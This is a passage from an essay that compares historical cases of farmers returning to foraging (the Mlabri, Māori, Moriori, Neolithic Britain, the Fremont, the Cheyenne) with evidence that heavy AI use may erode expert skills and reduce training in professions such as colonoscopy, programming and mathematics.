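Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues compared a stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, in 58 Mlabri (*Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*, 2005). All 58 had the same sequence. Researchers had never found another human population without any variation in this stretch. The Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, was almost as uniform. The 54 men tested had four types, which formed two pairs, each of near-identical types.

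So little variety suggests very few founders. To estimate how few, the team drew women at random from the mix of sequences found in a farming people of the region and counted how often they all had the same sequence. With the Akha, two women matched in 243 of 1,000 trials, but three matched in only about 7. A founding group with three or more unrelated women would almost certainly have left some variety. The same method gave an upper limit of three to six male founders, depending on which people the team drew from.

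Oota and colleagues conclude that one maternal line and one to four paternal lines founded the Mlabri 500 to 1,000 years ago. The maternal line could have come from a single woman or from a mother and her daughters. The group could also have lost its genetic variety over several generations instead of all at once. The dates are uncertain too. The central estimate is 770 years ago from the maternal line (plausible range 250 to 4,270) and 490 years ago from the paternal lines (170 to 1,290). The present population is consistent with a tiny founding group, since five people increasing by a little over 0.5 per cent a year would number about 300 after 770 years.

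### Whether the founders were farmers

A handful of foragers could have left the same genetic pattern, so the argument for farming ancestors depends on what the Mlabri share with their neighbours. Long-isolated foragers, such as the !Kung of southern Africa and the Andaman Islanders, have maternal lines that nearby farmers mostly lack. But the Mlabri maternal sequence also occurs among farming hill peoples, as do all the variants the team found elsewhere in the Mlabri genome.

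The Mlabri language is closest to those of two farming peoples, the Khmu and the Htin (also called Tin or Lua). One group of Htin tell a story in which, several hundred years ago, villagers put two children on a raft and sent them downriver. The children escaped into the forest, lived on wild food and became the Mlabri. The story fits the genetic evidence well, but neighbours might have made it up to explain why the Mlabri lived as they did.

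Waters (2005), in *Comment on "Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group"*, objected that the team had compared the Mlabri with the wrong people. The six farming groups in the study spoke unrelated languages and lived hundreds of kilometres to the west, and the study left out the Htin, Khmu, Hmong and northern Thai, who had dealt with the Mlabri. He thought it just as likely that the Mlabri were skilled foragers who began trading with settled villages about 600 years ago. In *Authors' Reply* (2005), Stoneking, Pakendorf and Oota answered that they had only suggested a return to foraging, and agreed that samples from the neighbours would help. They also noted that the Mlabri had no recorded or oral history of growing crops, which sets them apart from other highlanders but is hardly evidence that their ancestors farmed.

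Later studies filled the gap in the samples. In *Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri* (2010), Xu, Kangwanpong and colleagues compared more than 55,000 positions across the genome in 13 populations from Thailand. They found that the Mlabri were closest to the Htin, which they attribute mainly to common ancestry rather than recent intermarriage. Waters, still dissatisfied, reported in *Mla Bri Genetics and Anthropology in Northern Thailand* (2013) that some Mlabri did marry or have children with outsiders despite strong norms against it. He drew on two missionaries who had lived with the Mlabri for about 30 years.

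Intermarriage could explain the mitochondrial evidence more easily than the rest of the genome. If one woman from a farming village had joined a band of foragers and only her daughters' line had survived, every Mlabri would carry a farmer's mitochondrial DNA even though most of the founders had never farmed. For *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand* (2018), Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues sequenced complete mitochondrial genomes from 18 Mlabri and a large part of the Y chromosome from 10. They found one maternal line and two paternal lines, with an origin within about the past 1,000 years. Both paternal lines were close to those of the Htin, and one was also close to those of the Khmu. The maternal line was closest to those of three other peoples of north-eastern Thailand.

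In *Genetic diversity and ancestry of the Khmuic-speaking ethnic groups in Thailand* (2023), Kampuansai, Wongkomonched and colleagues found that both the Mlabri and the Htin have a strong genetic affinity with a person who lived in Laos in the Neolithic, when farming spread through the region. This is further evidence that the two groups share ancestors, but it does not show how those ancestors lived. Xu and colleagues likewise say that their data cannot settle whether the Mlabri returned to foraging or always foraged. It is more likely that the Mlabri had farming ancestors, because their closest relatives all farm and they seem to have become a separate group thousands of years after farming reached the region.

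### Why a few people might have stopped farming

Oota and colleagues suggest that the founding group was too small to farm. Na Nan (2009), in *Resource Contestation between Hunter-Gatherer and Farmer Societies*, doubts that people would lose their farming skills just because their group was small. A couple can clear and plant a plot by themselves, but they need seed and tools, must guard the crop from animals for months, and have nobody to borrow from if it fails. Wild food would have been safer for people who had left a village with little or nothing.

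They would also have known how to find it. Waters notes that most highland farmers in South-East Asia supplement their crops by foraging, so a family from almost any village would have had some of the necessary skills. Outsiders who described the Mlabri in the twentieth century found them trading forest products for rice and cloth, so even this return to foraging depended partly on other people's farms.

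The Mlabri stopped living by foraging when they lost access to the forest. Forest covered about 70 per cent of Thailand in 1910 and no more than 25 per cent by 2000. Fighting between the army and communist guerrillas drove the Mlabri out of some areas, and a timber company cut down much of the forest in the valley where Na Nan later studied them. From 1976 many of them worked for Hmong farmers. In 1999 the government settled one community on a site with protected forest on one side and Hmong fields on the other. According to Na Nan, its members have the skills to farm but no land to farm.

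### Foragers who never farmed

The Maniq, Thailand's other nomadic foragers, appear never to have given up foraging. About 250 of them live in small bands in the southern mountains. Kutanan and colleagues found three maternal lines among 11 Maniq, two of them closely related to those of foragers in Malaysia. The four men they tested shared a Y chromosome from a lineage about 41,000 years old. The samples are small, but they look very different from those of the Mlabri. The Maniq probably descend from people who were foraging in the region long before farmers arrived about 4,000 years ago.

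Yet the Maniq speak a language from the same large family as Htin and Khmu, and Kutanan and colleagues think farmers probably introduced it. People can evidently adopt their farming neighbours' language without adopting farming, which weakens any argument that a group must once have farmed because it speaks a farmers' language.

That argument has been central to the debate about the Punan, a loose name for many traditionally nomadic groups in the interior of Borneo. All of them speak Austronesian languages, a family that farmers carried south from Taiwan. Its reconstructed ancestral language had words for rice and millet. In *The Punan* (1986), the anthropologist Carl Hoffman argued that these groups were descended from farmers who had moved into the forest to collect resins, rattan and other goods for trade. He pointed out that each group's language and customs tended to be closer to those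 of the nearest farmers than to those of other Punan. If they were all descended from one ancient foraging people, we would expect them to be more alike.

Genetic evidence now suggests otherwise for at least some groups. In *Deep ancestry of Bornean hunter-gatherers supports long-term local ancestry dynamics* (2023), Pradiptajati Kusuma and colleagues studied the Punan Batu, Punan Tubu and Punan Aput of north-eastern Borneo. The three groups shared an ancestry that seems to have separated from that of the Austronesian farmers more than 7,500 years ago, well before those farmers reached the island. They also largely lacked a mainland Asian ancestry common among Borneo's farming peoples.

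The simplest explanation is that foragers already living in Borneo adopted the newcomers' languages, much as the Maniq seem to have done. Genes are better evidence of ancestry than language because a community can replace its language in a few generations. Still, three groups cannot represent everyone called Punan, and other groups may have farming ancestors. Researchers have proposed similar returns to foraging among the Guajá and Sirionó of lowland South America, but Oota and colleagues describe these as controversial too.

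### Polynesians beyond the range of their crops

The ancestors of the Māori were certainly farmers. They came from tropical islands where people grew taro, yams and tree crops, and reached New Zealand by about AD 1300. Most of these crops could not survive the winters there. The sweet potato did better because it matured within six months, but the far south seems to have been too cold even for it.

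The first settlers found plenty of wild food, including large flightless birds called moa, some weighing more than 200 kg, and colonies of fur seals along the coast. Seals were probably the main source of meat in most places for the first few generations, according to *The First New Zealanders*. *Early tropical crop production* (Prebble 2019) reports that wild foods dominate the remains at the earliest sites. People didn't need to clear the land or compete for it.

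When this wild food ran short, many people went back to farming where they could. Hunters had driven the moa to extinction by about 1450 to 1500 and had greatly reduced the seal colonies in the south. The World Economic Forum (2022) describes models based on radiocarbon dates in which the population moved back north and grew there between 1350 and 1450. The north was warmer and had soils well suited to crops. The University of Otago reports that human remains from Waikato, in the North Island, provide the first direct evidence that some Māori ate mainly plants before Europeans arrived.

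Some southerners seem to have tried as well. Barber and Higham's *Archaeological science meets Māori knowledge to model pre-Columbian sweet potato* (2021) describes storage pits at Pūrākaunui, on the Otago coast, more than 200 km south of the previously known limit for sweet potato. People built and used at least one of the pits between about 1430 and 1460. The pits are shaped like the cellars where Māori kept sweet potatoes over winter, and they contained starch grains. Barber and Higham identify eight of the grains as probably sweet potato, based on their size, shape and small central cavities.

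Eight grains are not much evidence, and they could have come from sweet potatoes that people brought by canoe from further north. Fish and shellfish dominate the food waste at the site. Southerners do not seem to have kept the crop for long, whether or not they grew it themselves. Barber and Higham suggest that a colder climate after 1450, political change or both cut off the supply. Southern Māori traditions also tell of lost or failed sweet potatoes. In one, a canoe loses its cargo in a storm, and the sweet potatoes turn into the round boulders on a North Otago beach.

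People in the far south then lived mainly on wild food until Europeans arrived. They stored some of it, including dried fern root. Southern Māori began growing potatoes, which tolerate cold much better than their earlier crops, within a few decades of Europeans bringing them. They had evidently given up crops because the crops failed, and three centuries of foraging did not stop them from planting again. This fits Weisdorf's model, in which people farm whenever farming is productive enough, whatever their ancestors did.

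### The Chatham Islands

The Moriori, whose ancestors came from New Zealand, settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 km to the east. Te Ara's *Te ohanga onamata a rohe* dates the settlement to around 1500. RNZ's *Testing finds Chatham Islands' waka Rēkohu from mid 1400s* reports interim radiocarbon dates suggesting that a canoe found on the main island arrived between 1440 and 1470. The finds included the first bottle gourd from an archaeological site on the island. The gourd may have grown as early as 1400, so it could have been brought from elsewhere as a container.

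None of the crops from tropical Polynesia could grow in the cool, overcast climate of the Chatham Islands. In a Moriori tradition that Davis and Solomon recount, an early visitor named Kahu plants sweet potato, finds that it will not grow, and leaves. Those who stayed lived on seals, fish, shellfish, eels, birds and fern root. Some of them may have given up little farming, because their ancestors seem to have left from the South Island, where many people already depended on wild food. This link also means that the Moriori and the southern Māori are not fully independent cases.

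The Moriori did keep one cultivated plant, the kopi tree. Maxwell, Howarth and colleagues (2016), in *Timing and importance of arboriculture and agroforestry*, find that the settlers brought it from New Zealand, propagated it in a difficult climate and managed the forests where it grew. Its raw kernels are poisonous, but the Moriori processed them into a starchy food that they could store. They are therefore best described as foragers who also tended trees, a way of life between foraging and farming that Bruce Smith called low-level food production.

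At their peak the Moriori numbered about 2,000, or roughly two per square kilometre. That is about ten times the average density that Galbraith's team simulated for regions where people lived mainly by gathering, largely because the Moriori got food from the sea. Seals were their main food, and Davis and Solomon report that the Moriori protected the supply by killing only old males and leaving no carcasses on the rocks, which would have driven the other seals away. Seals were still common in the islands when European ships arrived, whereas in New Zealand moa died out only about two centuries after people arrived.

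The Moriori case weakens two of the earlier arguments. Kopi kernels were difficult to process, and a population of 2,000 kept the skill for more than 300 years with little or no outside contact. This need not contradict Henrich's model, depending on how hard the process was, but it shows that small, isolated groups can keep techniques they use often. The Moriori also stored food without developing the marked inequality that Testart associated with storage. They chose leaders for their ability at tasks such as fishing, and their society was more equal than others in Polynesia, which suggests that people could abandon some of the institutions of farming as well as the crops.

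In the early 1800s, British sealers destroyed the seal colonies. In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived on a European ship. The Moriori decided to keep an old law against killing, and the newcomers killed around 300 of them and enslaved most of the others. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Distance had protected their way of life from more numerous neighbours until larger ships could make the crossing.

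### Cattle instead of wheat in Britain

Farming reached Britain from the European mainland in about 4000 BC. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) argue that people in Britain largely gave up growing cereals by about 3300 BC and lived mainly by herding until about 1500 BC, when crop growing expanded again. The population fell as cereals declined, and they think a worsening climate set off the change.

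Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested this account against plant remains from Scotland. She argues that the importance of crops probably varied between localities as well as regions, and warns against fitting a single explanation to such uneven evidence. Even if most people in southern England stopped growing wheat, others further north could have kept growing cereals.

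Two years later, Stevens and Fuller joined a larger study that partly fits both views. Bevan, Colledge and colleagues (2017), in *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production*, gathered more than 30,000 radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland. The number of dates, which they use as a rough index of population, rises steeply from about 4000 BC and falls between about 3500 and 3000 BC. All four regions they compared show the same rise and fall. They then used the dates that came directly from food remains to see how the share of each food changed.

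Wheat fell sharply after 3500 BC. Barley, which is hardier, took over at first, and later hazelnuts and cattle became more important. Hazelnuts, a staple of the foragers who had lived in Britain before farming, made up a larger share of the dated plant food for 500 years or more. Barley never disappeared, so the later evidence supports a decline in cereals, particularly wheat, but not their complete abandonment across the islands.

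Hazelnuts may look more important than they were. People threw the shells into the fire as waste, and charred shell survives well, but they tried not to burn their grain. A household that ate equal amounts of both would probably leave far more hazelnut shell than grain for archaeologists to date. This bias cannot explain why the share of hazelnuts changed over time unless people also changed how they disposed of their rubbish.

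The researchers disagree less about the cause. The population fell at the same time as the North Atlantic region had colder winters, wetter summers and more storms, which would have made wheat riskier to grow. Bevan and colleagues think climate explains the decline better than farmers exhausting their land, because the same fall happened in every region, but they accept that both may have contributed.

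Whatever the cause, people kept cattle and pigs rather than returning to foraging. They built Stonehenge during these centuries, so they could still organise a great deal of labour. A simple comparison between farming and foraging leaves out herding. As crops declined, people could put more effort into the animals they already owned, which could walk to new pasture and turn grass into milk and meat. Former fields would have made good grazing. A family that gave up wheat therefore had little reason to give up its herd as well.

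Britain also shows that a smaller population is not enough to make farmers return to foraging. People there gathered more nuts after the population fell, but they did not become foragers. There was certainly more wild food per person than before, but it is unclear whether it could have fed everyone, because radiocarbon dates can show that numbers fell but not how many people were left.

### Maize growers of Utah and the Great Plains

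From about AD 300 to 1300, people archaeologists call the Fremont grew maize in what is now Utah and parts of the neighbouring states. Some lived in villages and depended heavily on maize, while others also ate a lot of wild food. Maize growing then ended across most of the area. When Europeans arrived, most people there were foragers.

The best evidence that the Fremont themselves changed their diet comes from skeletons found in the marshes beside the Great Salt Lake, where fish, waterfowl and edible plants were plentiful. Maize leaves a distinctive mix of carbon isotopes in the bones of people who eat it. In *Climate and Diet in Fremont Prehistory* (2002), Joan Coltrain and Steven Leavitt used this to show that people there ate widely varying amounts of maize until about AD 1150, after which it largely dropped out of their diet.

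Elsewhere the farmers may have moved away or died. Many archaeologists think the ancestors of the Ute, Shoshone and Southern Paiute spread into the region around this time, so the later foragers may not have descended from the Fremont. The skeletons are fairly good evidence of a local return to wild food, but for the region as a whole it is hard to tell whether the farmers went back to foraging or other people replaced them.

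On the Great Plains, by contrast, written records and oral history overlap with the period when some societies gave up farming. In the eighteenth century, some of the Cheyenne lived in villages of earth-covered lodges in what is now North Dakota and grew maize. By the early nineteenth century, they lived in tents and followed the bison on horseback. The Crow had earlier separated from the Hidatsa, who farmed beside the Missouri River, and also became bison hunters. Tobacco was the only crop the Crow continued to plant.

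Horses, which spread north from Spanish settlements in the seventeenth century, made hunting far more productive. In the earlier example of the plot and the terrace, if horses raised the yield of foraging from 85 units of food a year to 130, even a family with a terrace would switch to foraging. Attacks by better-armed neighbours also pushed the Cheyenne westward, and smallpox made crowded villages dangerous.

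These hunters still depended on farming in some ways. They relied on a domesticated animal, the horse, and traded meat and hides for maize at the Missouri villages. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, who lived in those villages, also had horses and hunted bison but continued to farm, so good hunting allowed people to give up crops but did not force them to.

The Cheyenne lived this way for only about a century. By the late 1880s, commercial hunters had reduced the bison from tens of millions to perhaps a thousand, and the United States had confined the Plains peoples to reservations.

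### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table rates the evidence that people with farming ancestors came to live mainly on wild food.

| Case | Population pressure | Available land | Wild food | Surviving skills | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mlabri | Very low, with a handful of founders | Mountain forest, until the late twentieth century | Forest plants and game, plus barter | Probably good, as highland farmers also forage | Moderate: farming ancestry is likely but unproven |
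| Southern New Zealand | Low | Plentiful, with no earlier inhabitants | Very rich at first, later mainly fish and shellfish | Good at sea; new on land | Strong |
| Chatham Islands | Low at first; about 2,000 people at the peak | Few or no earlier inhabitants | Rich in seals, fish and birds | Good, including kopi processing | Strong, though people also tended trees |
| Britain | Falling after about 3500 BC | More per person as numbers fell | Hazelnuts and game | Gathering never stopped | Strong for a decline in wheat; weak for a return to foraging, as herding continued |
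| Punan | Low | Large areas of rainforest | Wild sago, pigs and fruit | Probably never lost | Weak: genetic evidence favours persistence in the groups studied |
| Fremont | Uncertain | Large areas, but possibly with newcomers | Rich in the marshes, patchy elsewhere | Good, as many had always foraged | Moderate beside the Great Salt Lake; weak elsewhere |
| Cheyenne | Low | Wide but contested | Very rich in bison, once people had horses | Good at hunting; riding was new | Strong, though they traded for maize |

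In all the better-supported cases, people had plenty of wild food for their numbers. This makes population the most important of the five barriers, but the cases are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because any group that lived by foraging had to be small enough for wild food to support it. Low numbers were also not enough for people to give up farming, since people in Britain and on China's Central Plains kept farming after their populations fell.

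Whether a society gave up farming seems to have depended on how well farming worked compared with the alternatives. Tropical crops failed in the Chathams and southern New Zealand, and horses transformed hunting on the Plains. In the lower Ica valley, where floods and wind ruined the fields, some households returned to seafood and wild plants. The Mlabri are the hardest to explain this way because their neighbours farmed the same hills successfully, though a few people without seed or a village would have found it much harder.

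Lost skills did not prevent any of these returns, partly because most of these people had never stopped hunting, fishing or gathering. The table includes no population that had lived on grain for 100 generations and bought its fish, which would have been a harder test. The cases also provide little evidence about whether heavy investment makes farming hard to give up, because none of these peoples left behind extensive terraces or canals. The Cheyenne gave up cleared fields and solid houses, but a household could replace either within a few years.

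Small groups dominate the table partly because their returns to foraging are easier to recognise. Suppose 100 small communities and 100 large ones farm in a region, and 10 of each go back to foraging. If researchers can identify half of the small communities that returned but only a tenth of the large ones, they will find five small cases and one large one, even though both kinds of community gave up farming at the same rate.

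A large population's return to foraging is hard to identify because the population would have to shrink before it could live on wild food. Archaeologists would find empty villages followed by scattered camps, and might reasonably conclude that the farmers had left and foragers had moved in, as many do for the Fremont. Genetic evidence could also miss a large return. The Mlabri stand out because they had so few founders. If 500 Htin had moved into the forest together, their descendants would have kept much of the Htin's genetic diversity, and their DNA would have shown no sign of a recent founding event.

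Very small returns to foraging can also go unnoticed, because families who spent a generation in the woods and then rejoined a village would leave almost nothing to find. Prebble notes that Polynesians settled some subtropical islands only briefly, and that they may have left because wild food declined. The known cases therefore leave out many failed attempts, as well as large returns that looked like something else. We cannot use them to work out how much more often small communities went back than large ones. The argument that size mattered has to rest mainly on calculating how many people wild food could feed.

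How these returns to foraging ended is easier to establish. Loggers, the state and farmers took the Mlabri's forest, invaders took the Moriori's islands, and commercial hunters and the United States government ended bison hunting on the Plains. Outgrowing their wild food did not drive any of these peoples back to farming, although it may have done so in New Zealand as the moa and seals declined. This supports the competitive ratchet of Richerson and colleagues, though competition could take centuries to reach people who lived far enough away.

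## Human skills under heavy use of AI

The peoples who gave up farming could still hunt, fish and gather, mostly because they had never stopped. People who rely heavily on AI may find it harder to go back if they stop doing the work themselves. Experienced people may get worse at a task once AI helps them with it, and beginners who use AI may never learn it properly. If employers want fewer beginners, or the work no longer looks worth learning, too few people may start training to replace the experts who retire. An expert might lose skill within months, while a shortage of trainees would take most of a working life to have its full effect.

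Farmers who forgot how to track deer seldom needed the skill as long as their crops grew. But people who use AI often need the skill it replaces to check its work, so losing that skill can do harm long before anyone tries to manage without AI.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor looks.

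*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compares how often doctors found adenomas without AI in the three months before its introduction and on AI-free days in the three months after.

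The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) when working without it. That is about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000, with a plausible range of 16 to 105. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop.

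The main objection is that the comparison was not randomized. Once AI was available, the date decided which patients had it, but this did not make the patients before and after its arrival alike. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

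Other details suggest caution. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those centres had just had a few good months beforehand. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in this study.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

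| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. This trial was not randomized either, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. The Norwegian trial could therefore have missed a loss, though one smaller than the Polish estimate of 31 per cent.

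The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without forgetting what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Reduced attention would be bad for patients on AI-free days, but it would do little to prevent doctors from giving up AI altogether.

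### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial of beginners. The participants were 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The researchers assigned 26 to learn Trio with an AI assistant and 26 to learn it without one. Everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

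InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. A gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 100 trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The quiz gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and so had more practice at fixing them. Debugging is also the skill people most need when they check code written by AI.

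Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How people worked | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
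| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Had no AI | 26 | 23 | 67% |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI, in about the same time. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Curious programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and may learn more even without AI.

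The trial lasted about an hour and covered one software library, which no participant needed for a job. The assistant, GPT-4o, could only answer in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using AI agents, which write and test code with little human involvement. That seems likely, but their trial did not test it.

The researchers also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings.

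*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines competitive programmers outside the laboratory. Newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, in a way that fits AI use, while established programmers seem to have kept their habits. Similarly, in southern Yemen, older people still knew the local wild plants, but many young people had never learned them. The study cannot show that AI caused the change, and practising differently does not necessarily mean having less skill.

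### Trials in which AI helped people learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic with or without access to AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. In an older trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned to program with AI did about as well without it as those who had never had it, including a week later.

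These results differ from Shen and Tamkin's partly because the undergraduates were there to learn a topic, while the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. Many jobs are more like the programmers' task.

How much people learn also depends on the design of the AI. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a trial in a Turkish high school in which some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used the version with hints scored about the same as them. *AI Cosmos* (2026) also found that people learned more from a purpose-built learning environment than from a plain AI assistant. So AI does not have to stop beginners from learning, but the tools people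 use to get work done quickly may not be the ones that teach them best.

### Fewer people starting out

Even a good AI tutor can do little for a profession if nobody enters it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

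This figure combines two changes reported in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in this age group fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employment fell only in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and held steady or rose where they use it to assist workers.

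Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the fall. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that higher interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell most. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect of AI became much weaker once the researchers accounted for remote work. It also cites a study of online job advertisements in 110 economies, which found that advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

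Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. But whether a skill survives depends more on how many people start in occupations that use it than on the unemployment rate. A graduate who becomes an estate agent instead of a programmer has a job but isn't learning to program.

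Mathematics may be an early case of beginners leaving a field by choice, because AI became able to do mathematical research in 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

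The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues do not present it as rigorous research. It also recorded only what people expected to do, and many who expected to leave may stay.

The written answers are more useful for understanding how training could break down. One respondent's first paper began as a simple but tedious calculation for an older student, who then became a mentor for the rest of the PhD. AI could now do that calculation, so the older student would have less reason to ask for help. Another respondent would have preferred never to use AI but felt pressure to keep up with people who did, and would have followed a shared rule limiting its use. Each researcher gains by using AI, but all of them may learn less as a result. Weisdorf's farmers faced a similar dilemma over family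 size.

### How long a profession would take to rebuild

None of these studies tested whether a profession, let alone a society, could do all its work without AI. Most lasted between an hour and a few months, and most measured a single task. The long-run effect of losing trainees therefore has to be calculated, and the calculation here uses invented numbers.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 40-year careers, so that 25 people join and 25 retire each year. If recruitment falls by 19 per cent, the profession shrinks to about 810 people over 40 years but can still train newcomers. If recruitment stops, 750 experts are left after 10 years. After 30 years, 250 are left, all within 10 years of retirement.

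Now suppose the profession needs to return to 1,000 experts. Training takes five years, and each expert can supervise two trainees at a time, who then become experts and supervise others, so the number of experts triples every five years. If simulators or AI teaching let each expert supervise nine trainees, the number grows tenfold every five years.

| Experts left | Years to rebuild with two trainees each | Years to rebuild with nine trainees each |
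|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 35 | 15 |

Losing nine-tenths of the remaining experts adds only 5 or 10 years, as long as somebody is left to teach. The real delay would probably be longer, because some experts would retire along the way and all would have their own work to do. Trainees would also make mistakes in the meantime. If Henrich's model is right, the hardest skills would be the most difficult to keep in a profession with few learners.

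Trainees need practice as well as teachers. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that put the number of colonoscopies needed for adequate detection at 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. At 10 a week, 539 would take about a year, and that is for one skill in someone who is already a doctor. Training a specialist from the beginning takes more than a decade in many countries.

### Skills that are hard to write down

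Foragers kept most of their knowledge in their heads, so it could die with them. Modern professions have manuals, recordings and computer code, but these are much less useful for preserving tacit skills, which people can perform but cannot fully explain. A programmer can look up the commands in Trio, a Python library, but it is harder to write down how an experienced programmer guesses where a bug is.

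Some tacit skills are still fairly easy to teach. Trainee doctors could watch recordings of colonoscopies, say where they see a polyp and compare their answers with the laboratory results. Skills are harder to recover when feedback is slow or when people pass them on mainly in conversation. Published proofs, for example, usually leave out failed attempts. One of the young mathematicians compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which lets people cross without exploring the valley. Before AI, this respondent wrote, people could usually find somebody who had made the journey on foot.

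Even detailed instructions can omit something essential. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it took years. The original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The first workers had not known the impurity was important, and modern purification removed it.

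### Compared with the loss of foraging

Farming communities usually took generations to lose a foraging skill, but a profession could lose its experts within one career, and the Polish doctors' results worsened within three months. Many farmers kept their foraging skills by using them part of the time. The doctors also kept practicing, and did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If their worse results reflect a real loss of skill, part-time practice may preserve expert skills less well than it preserved foraging skills.

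People today can also do more to keep a skill they rarely use. Airline pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators, although few will ever have one in flight. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that students learn mathematics both with and without AI, and that departments rely more on discussion, oral exams and mentoring. But such practice takes time, and a firm or university that skips it may get ahead of those that do not, at least for a while.

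AI could help teach the skills it replaced, but only if people still have access to it. A hospital that stopped trusting AI to find polyps could still use it to prepare lessons, and could have doctors look for polyps without it one day a week while they regained their skills. People in the district that shrank over 69 years could relearn foraging just as gradually. If a cyberattack or a war cut off the hospital's AI overnight, the hospital would have to depend on the doctors who could already work without AI.

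## Output, investment and institutions that come to depend on AI

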